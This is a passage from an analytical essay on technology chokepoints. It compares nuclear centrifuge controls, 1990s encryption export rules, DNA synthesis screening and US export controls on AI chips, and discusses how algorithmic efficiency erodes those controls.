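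The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, so its board refers them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Iran's case shows how long this takes. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, UN sanctions followed, and a deal to limit the programme came only in 2015. The United States withdrew from the deal three years later.

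Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, thinks the overall record is nevertheless good. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), he counted nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities while members of the treaty. All but Iraq and Syria gave up these activities, or were persuaded to, well short of a weapon. The count seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, later withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Even with North Korea included, the record is much better than many people expected in the 1960s.

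### Are centrifuges within almost anyone's reach?

Kemp, who teaches at MIT and has advised the US State Department, doubts that supply controls deserve much of the credit. His argument concerns the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. One machine separates very little, so a plant links many together. According to *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, by the 1960s a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

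Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or goods that exporters can control. In a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014, edited by Henry Sokolski), he reports that twenty countries acquired centrifuges. Seventeen began with small, simple machines that export rules do not effectively cover, and fourteen reached a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) also reports fourteen. Jenkins gives thirteen, and MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, mentions 21 programmes, but these differences hardly affect the argument.

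The programmes were also small and quick. Kemp found that those with known dates took about 25 months on average to develop a basic machine ready for mass production. American and British teams that started in 1960 took about 15 months, with no more than 15 technical staff and metalworking equipment like that in a college workshop. The British then hired unskilled workers, "milkmen" in Kemp's account, to make parts for a pilot plant. Australia's programme was the slowest, at almost six years, but it never had more than six people.

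Centrifuge plants are also very hard for outsiders to detect, whereas reactors give off heat and radioactive traces. By Kemp's account in Sokolski's volume, the Soviet Union opened its first large centrifuge plant in 1957, and American intelligence learned of it only about 34 years later, when the Russians told them. An early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a plant in secret, though it would need help to do so quickly. The commission nevertheless published reports on the Soviet design between 1958 and 1960, and most later programmes started from those reports.

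### What the Khan network changed

Accounts of how centrifuges spread usually focus on theft and smuggling. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. In December 1975 he left suddenly for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). He later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

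Kemp thinks the importance of Khan's network is exaggerated. Khan had stolen an advanced and difficult design, and the drawings lacked key manufacturing details, so Pakistan might have moved faster with a simpler machine of its own. His customers received the same design. Khan may also have exposed them, because intelligence agencies were watching him. Kemp believes that only Iraq and South Africa received foreign help good enough to gain a useful capability sooner, and in both cases it came from experienced German engineers.

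By contrast, the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* concluded that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own, so they concentrated on buying from abroad. If so, stricter export controls could have made a large difference. But controls and inspectors did not catch Iraq. At a Wilson Center event, David Albright, who worked with the IAEA there, credited the 1991 Gulf War with doing so.

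Kemp's count shows that small teams can build centrifuges, but it is weaker evidence about what any particular government could do. Many of his independent programmes were in industrial countries such as Sweden, Italy and Japan, while the governments that most alarmed Washington usually sought the technology abroad. Kemp answers that several of them, including Pakistan and Iran, had programmes before foreign help arrived, but nobody can know how those programmes would have gone without it. He also told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked institutions able to run a research programme, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

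Export controls may therefore be more useful for detecting nuclear weapons programs than for stopping them, because a government that has to buy forbidden parts must deal with people whom other governments are watching. Kemp warns that this advantage could disappear if future governments learn from Khan's customers and build simple machines at home.

### Motives and what the controls bought

Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. Kemp told MIT News that many seem content with knowing they could, and that they value good relations with countries such as the United States more than a bomb. He recommends addressing the threats and the desire for status that make governments want nuclear weapons.

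A state that never wanted a bomb does not count as a success for governance under the definition of effective constraint, because it was not willing to pursue one. Taiwan and South Korea are stronger cases because both had weapons programmes and gave them up under political pressure. Kemp notes that such pressure has worked mainly on states that rely on a strong opponent of proliferation for their security. It failed with Pakistan and Iran. American protection was in effect a different chokepoint, because Taiwan and South Korea could not easily replace it.

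The old supply controls still have some value. Kemp says that technology was once a real barrier that slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. So fissile material remained a strong chokepoint for at least 25 years after Hiroshima, which was long enough for slow diplomacy to produce the IAEA and the NPT. The controls still make secret programmes harder, and Jenkins stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish them. But they cannot take back knowledge a country already has, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* describes Iran's growing mastery of centrifuge design as irreversible knowledge.

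### Encryption had no uranium

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which explained how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. Within a year or so, three researchers at MIT produced a practical system, now called RSA, and offered their paper by post to readers of *Scientific American*.

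The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had good reason to worry about public research on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such research might break arms-export law. In 1978 the government used a patent law to impose secrecy orders on a Wisconsin computer scientist's invention and a telephone scrambler from Seattle. It lifted both orders within months, after protests. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers before publication. Some did, but the research continued in the open.

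Secrecy could not have worked for long even if every American had cooperated. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, found the main ideas of public-key cryptography a few years before Diffie and Hellman and kept them secret until 1997, but the Americans found them independently. Physicists had tried to keep fission research secret before the war, but anyone who learned their results would still have needed a huge factory to make the material for a bomb, whereas someone who had read the RSA paper needed only a computer to apply it.

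### Limits on key length

The government had more success controlling exports. It treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 it quickly approved exports of some mass-market software with keys no longer than 40 bits.

Officials tried to limit the length of encryption keys, which any programmer could change. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find a 40-bit key that protected a message from the Netscape browser, by trying the possibilities on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one, and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an attacker can handle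 one more bit after each 18 months, while a programmer can lengthen a key from 40 to 128 bits in an afternoon.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to create a scarce input by proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each keep half of the information needed to unlock the chip, and police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. If everyone had used Clipper, the government would have controlled the supply of secure telephones.

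But the scheme was voluntary, and people could buy or write encryption without a back door. Foreign customers did not want equipment that the US government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part of the system that identified the chip to the police and still encrypt their calls. Few private buyers wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years, though it kept pressing companies to store spare keys in other ways.

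### How the controls came apart

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program for strong encryption called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal authorities investigated whether he had illegally exported a munition, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the program on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and turned them back into working software.

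Courts made the rules harder to defend. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, which the US Constitution protects, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeal court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it never became settled law. Another appeal court took a similar view of code in 2000.

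Businesses probably did more than judges to weaken the controls. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors without any benefit to security. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 1998 the US government had persuaded other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to accept some limits, but Israel, which had a strong security-software industry, was not a member. In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

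### What the delay was worth

The encryption controls constrained American companies, which were able and eager to sell strong products abroad but for years sold weak ones. Some found it easier to ship the weak version everywhere, so Americans at home got weaker encryption too. The NSA presumably read messages it would otherwise have missed, though only people with access to its records could say how many. The controls achieved very little against determined foreign governments or careful criminals after 1991.

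US export controls on encryption probably slowed its spread among ordinary people more than among the NSA's main targets. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections didn't reach about half until early 2017, although cost and indifference must explain most of the delay after 2000. The controls also had effects after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys of the 1990s and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

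The PGP case suggests that open-weight AI models will be hard to control after release, because a model file is as easy to copy as PGP was. It is a much weaker guide to control before release, because training a model can require a billion-dollar data centre, which writing PGP did not.

### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis is much easier for officials to control because it has a physical product and identifiable sellers. Researchers send a sequence to a company as text and receive the molecule by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from its published sequence, and suppliers began to worry about who else might try something similar. In 2006 a US government advisory board recommended that policy focus on the point when a digital sequence becomes a physical order (Hopkins 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

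DNA suppliers that screen orders check the customer and use software to compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds growing agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a worrying sequence, check further whether the customer and the intended use are legitimate. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* recommends that suppliers refuse suspicious orders and report them where appropriate, while governments investigate the people behind them. This division of labour suits a slow institution because the supplier can check an order before it ships without waiting for a ministry.

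Screening of DNA synthesis orders is widespread but incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol, has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. That figure measures capacity rather than the number of companies, and a customer refused by a large firm can look for a small one. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, aims for more than 80% of suppliers and benchtop-machine makers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Current screening also has known technical weaknesses, which is one reason to test it.

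### Which DNA rules bind anyone

Screening of DNA synthesis orders was voluntary for most of its history. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace American policy from private software in the mid-2000s to voluntary government guidance in 2010 and a revision in 2023. A 2024 framework directed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials about three months to revise the framework.

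The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

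| Rule | Whom it affects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control laws in more than 50 countries | Suppliers that ship dangerous sequences abroad | Binding |
| US policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science money and the suppliers that sell to them | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| Industry protocol, ISO standard and British guidance | Suppliers that choose to follow them | Voluntary in themselves |
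| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers, including those with only private customers if the sponsors adopt NTI's proposal | Not yet law |

The American policy affects more orders than it formally covers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, so few large suppliers would want to lose them. A supplier that screens those customers' orders may find it simplest to screen all orders. Hopkins expects American market rules to encourage screening abroad in the same way, while Britain, the EU and New Zealand develop their own measures.

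But a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. A bill from January 2026 would close most of this gap by requiring the Commerce Department to write rules for everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the machines that produce it, according to a summary by ARI (2026). Major American suppliers support a law for the whole market, partly because careful firms now have to compete with careless ones. Until Congress acts, a future president can rewrite the policy, and NIST has to do its part with whatever money it gets.

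The policy's critics also disagree about how much screening can achieve. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy as a start that will make misuse harder, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that some routes to a dangerous pathogen do not require DNA made from scratch, so synthetic DNA does not fully pass the test of necessity. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural epidemics too.

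### When the customer owns the machine

Benchtop synthesisers threaten the chokepoint more directly because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Centrifuges had roughly the same effect on uranium enrichment, when states that used to buy enriched uranium learned to make it in a modest building.

The November policy is meant to build screening into the synthesiser itself. New synthesisers for federally funded laboratories will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, and they may work offline only under NIST-approved conditions. This control has a better chance of lasting than controls on centrifuges, because building a good synthesiser takes specialised engineering and most laboratories will prefer to buy one. Officials will then have to monitor a few manufacturers instead of every laboratory.

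The rule does not cover machines already in use, however. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer replacements, but 王 reports that it does not require this. Private laboratories can also keep buying machines without the new safeguards unless Congress passes a wider law. Each machine sold before then may work for years, so the consequences of a late decision depend largely on how quickly benchtop machines improve and how many are sold in the meantime.

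## Computer chips as a chokepoint for AI

Frontier AI depends on equipment that is much harder to make or hide than a DNA synthesiser. Ten years ago, a handful of chips was enough to train a leading model. It now takes tens of thousands working together, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI (Somala and Bye, 2026). Only a few companies can make these chips, and those companies depend on even fewer suppliers.

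### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project patterns onto silicon. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet light. This light hardly occurs naturally on Earth, so the machine makes it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, then collects it with extremely smooth mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, which cost well over $100 million each.

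The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. Without this memory, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

Advanced chips do well on three of the tests for a chokepoint. Frontier models need them, few firms supply them, and buyers who are refused them cannot easily find a substitute. They are also scarce, though less so every year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

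Computer chips only partly pass the test of detectability, because a large data centre is conspicuous but a single chip is hard to detect. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, used commercial satellite images of a campus in Inner Mongolia, where builders had demolished villages to make room. It counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated that four buildings could supply their computers with 286 megawatts, more than the average use of 200,000 American homes. A single chip fits in a suitcase, and most people who buy one want it for something harmless, so a purchase is less suspicious than a purchase of plutonium would be.

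All the crucial suppliers are in the United States or friendly countries. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, so a US agency can restrict what a Taiwanese manufacturer sells to a Chinese customer.

### Controls, loopholes and reversals

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making them. The limit covered a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, which were similar to the restricted chips but had slower data links. Officials took a year to close this loophole by dropping the data-link test. During that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had access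 to H800s, and it later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. Officials had made much the same mistake as with encryption keys, by regulating a number that engineers could easily adjust.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated slowly but had plenty of fast memory, which made it better suited to running a model than training one. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. The rules on chipmaking machinery and memory changed less often. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan restricted some older equipment, and in December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory.

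The AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader plan that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, never took effect. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but formally repealed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). During the eighteen months in between, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

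In December 2025 President Trump loosened the export controls further, saying Nvidia could sell China the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The government would take 25% of the proceeds as a fee. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule put the decision into effect by having officials review each licence application individually instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

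By 24 February, Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China, an enforcement official told Congress (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. More buyers had licences by July, but Li (2026) still called deliveries negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

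Part of the explanation is that Beijing had its own controls. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive did not say why (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

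This episode makes the effect of American policy harder to judge. For much of 2026, Chinese companies went without H200s that Washington was willing to let them have. That shortage is poor evidence that American controls were working, because the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and may have preferred the shortage.

### Renting what you cannot buy

A Chinese company can use chips outside China by renting time on a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and sending its work over the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, updated in September 2025, listed computing by third parties among the things still open to Chinese customers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, puts the foreign capacity that China accesses this way at the equivalent of about 1 million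 Nvidia H100s in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Analysts use the H100, a chip from 2022, as a common unit.

The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of also diverting chips to China itself. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, the department inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the Treasury secretary publicly complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company.

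New rules followed within days. Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence if they know it will provide computing power equivalent to roughly 760 H100s or more to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster adds that chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too, because of the risk that someone will pass them on.

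The bureau said in its announcement (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a regulator to say. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Officials had noticed the problem at least two years earlier, so most of the delay was in deciding to act. Once the White House wanted a rule, it took effect three days after it was published for inspection. A bill on remote access had passed the House but not the Senate.

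### Can China make its own?

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's best machines, so it prints fine patterns with older ones in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's flagship chip for the year is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and a seventh as fast as its B300. At those rates, Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power that year.

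That is less than a million H100s' worth, so the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad may be at least as large as a year of Huawei's production. If the November rule works, it threatens a very large part of these companies' supply.

Huawei is trying to compensate for its manufacturing disadvantage. It can build bigger chips, design them for less precise arithmetic, which many AI tasks tolerate, and wire thousands of them together. From 2030 it plans to stack circuits on top of each other in its AI chips. These methods help, but Nvidia is using similar ones with better circuits and expects to start stacking in 2028. Somala and Bye therefore expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. They also do not expect Chinese machines to replace ASML's best before then.

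The campus in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that its working chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere between 36,000 and 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

Huang argued while he ran Nvidia that the controls had failed, because they pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei and gave Chinese engineers a reason to catch up. Nvidia had a large market to lose, but James also describes Chinese chips taking over the Chinese market. However, China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls. The controls have probably increased demand for Huawei's chips while making good ones much harder to produce, and so far the second effect looks larger.

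### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so analysts often use the gap between them to judge the chip controls. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy whatever chips it likes, so access to chips does not explain all of the lag.

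How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the ability being measured. Epoch AI's index gives an average lag of four months since January 2026 (Epoch AI). In October, the research group found a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity by comparing GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for such work, with earlier closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had measured a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

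The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and a company that is trying to catch up has more reason to do so. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached a score internally before they released a model, so the gap between the labs is probably longer than the gap between their products.

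### Why a short lag does not settle the question

The chip controls may still constrain China even if its best models are only three months behind, because chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run. If one copy needs eight H100s, the Inner Mongolian campus could run about 10,000 copies at once, and Colossus 2 about 140,000. This difference doesn't affect a single chat, but it could matter more than a few months of model quality to a government that wants AI agents to search all its rival's software for weaknesses, or to a company that uses them to do research.

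Copying also shortens the lag. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities independently. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an industry newsletter, describes Chinese developers as relying on smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and says that the US government and American companies acted against all three in November. A developer that depends on copying can stay close behind the leader but is unlikely to overtake it that way, and the length of its lag depends partly on how easy the leader's models are to copy.

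The most important comparison is with a world without the controls, and the best evidence for it is how Chinese companies behaved. They rented computing capacity abroad and bought chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened, which they would hardly have done if they could have bought the best ones freely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. These companies had the will, skill and money to continue, so the controls seem to have constrained them, at least by slowing them down, though how much is unclear.

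Better evidence may come soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months as chip controls and the crackdown on distillation both tighten. If the lag stays at three months through 2027 despite enforcement of the new rules, the case for chips as a chokepoint will be much weaker.

### How efficiency wears the chokepoint down

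A restriction on chips that keeps a model out of somebody's reach today may not do so in five years, because better training methods get the same result from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold each year, the time t in years for it to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r)

Suppose a group can get only a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous capability needs today. If the requirement falls threefold each year (r = 3), the group will have enough compute in ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years, even if it never obtains another chip.

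For training, researchers most often cite the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A hundredfold drop takes 6.64 halvings.

| Assumption about training | Yearly fall, r | Time for a hundredfold drop |
|---|---|---|
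| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 | 7.8 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 4.4 years |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 | 2.8 years |
| Halving every 8 months, sped up 1.9-fold | 7.2 | 2.3 years |

Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023, so their figure may well be out of date. The last row in the table is a guess at how much that could matter. It assumes that progress in training efficiency sped up by a factor of 1.9, the acceleration METR found in Anthropic's benchmark scores, though nobody has shown that it did.

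Epoch AI published a much higher figure in September 2026, estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. With r = 13, the hundredfold drop would take only 1.8 years. But this figure measures the cost of using a finished model to answer questions, which also falls when chips become cheaper, companies cut their prices, or a small model is trained to imitate a large one. Someone training a new model without a big data centre gets only part of this benefit.

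The cost of running a model matters once its weights are public. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a model six to seven months behind the frontier, attacked Firefox by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each by building web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It did not manage the same with Chrome. Export controls on chips would not stop a criminal with $1,000 from renting the computing power for this attack.

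### What the fall in pretraining loss means for chips

Training may recently have changed more than Ho's figures suggest. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. This acceleration is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before.

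r has not necessarily risen sevenfold, because loss falls both when a company finds better methods and when it uses more chips. The difference matters to a regulator because better methods would weaken the chokepoint faster, while gains from using more chips would confirm that progress at the frontier depends on them.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), gw argues for a fairly mundane mix of causes. In this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. In 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing power it already had. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and will not last. gw does not claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems reasonable for a curve that comes from one company.

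Pretraining loss also leaves out a growing part of what makes models capable. Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could make a model much more dangerous at that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

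### The frontier keeps needing more chips

Supporters of chip controls have a good reply to the argument from efficiency. When a leading company finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute, it uses all its chips to train a better model. The compute behind the top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year, according to an estimate quoted in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025). Methods were improving throughout that period. Control over chips may therefore affect who builds the most capable systems long after it has stopped restricting access to any particular capability.

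The same growth explains why even a severe chip shortage causes only a short lag. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 2.8-fold, a leading developer's effective compute grows almost 13-fold a year. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. At that ratio, a developer with a seventh of the leader's chips, growing at the same rate, would reach the leader's present position in about nine months. With a twenty-fifth of the leader's chips, which is the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, it would take about fifteen months.

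These figures are rough, since companies rather than countries train models, and one company may concentrate its chips more than another. But they suggest that a shortage of chips alone would produce a lag longer than three months, so copying and rented capacity probably do a lot to shorten the lag. They also suggest that chip controls are unlikely to hold a determined rival back by many years while the frontier is moving this fast.

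The US government has so far used the chokepoint against competitors. Almost three-quarters of the computing power has gone to the United States, and the chip controls don't limit what companies there may train. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would use chips to stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. They warn that efficiency gains would soon make any fixed limit obsolete. At Ho's central rate, after 2.2 years a developer could stay below the limit and train a model that would have needed ten times as much compute when governments set the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and companies would find each cut harder to accept than the last.

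How useful chip controls are depends on the danger. Helping someone make a biological weapon takes a fixed level of capability, and chip controls can only delay the day when many people have it. An AI that its own developer cannot control would probably appear first at the frontier, where chips remain a constraint. But most frontier developers are American, so the US government, which is best placed to cut off their chips, is also the government that most wants them to win. The United States was in a similar position in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb and was also proposing how to control it.

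## Whether violations can be detected

If the United States or China limited AI training at home, it would want to know that the other was doing the same. How easily either could check depends partly on the technology. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show whether a fermentation tank contains a vaccine or anthrax.

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain such differences systematically. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so a negotiator learns little from the label alone. Vaynman and Volpe instead rated technologies on two other traits.

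Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military or forbidden use from its permitted use. Vaynman and Volpe judged it by how much the military and civilian versions differ physically, how separately they develop, how each is deployed, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Battleships score high because cargo ships don't carry heavy guns and armour.

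Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It can be judged by the technology's range of uses and by how cheaply people can adopt it. Integration matters for inspections because inspectors see more than they came to check. A nuclear plant is fairly isolated, so a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. A visit to a drone factory could reveal a lot about other weapons and valuable commercial products.

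Vaynman and Volpe applied these ratings to 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of the technologies changed over time, which made 29 cases. For each case, they examined agreements, failed talks and the problems negotiators complained about.

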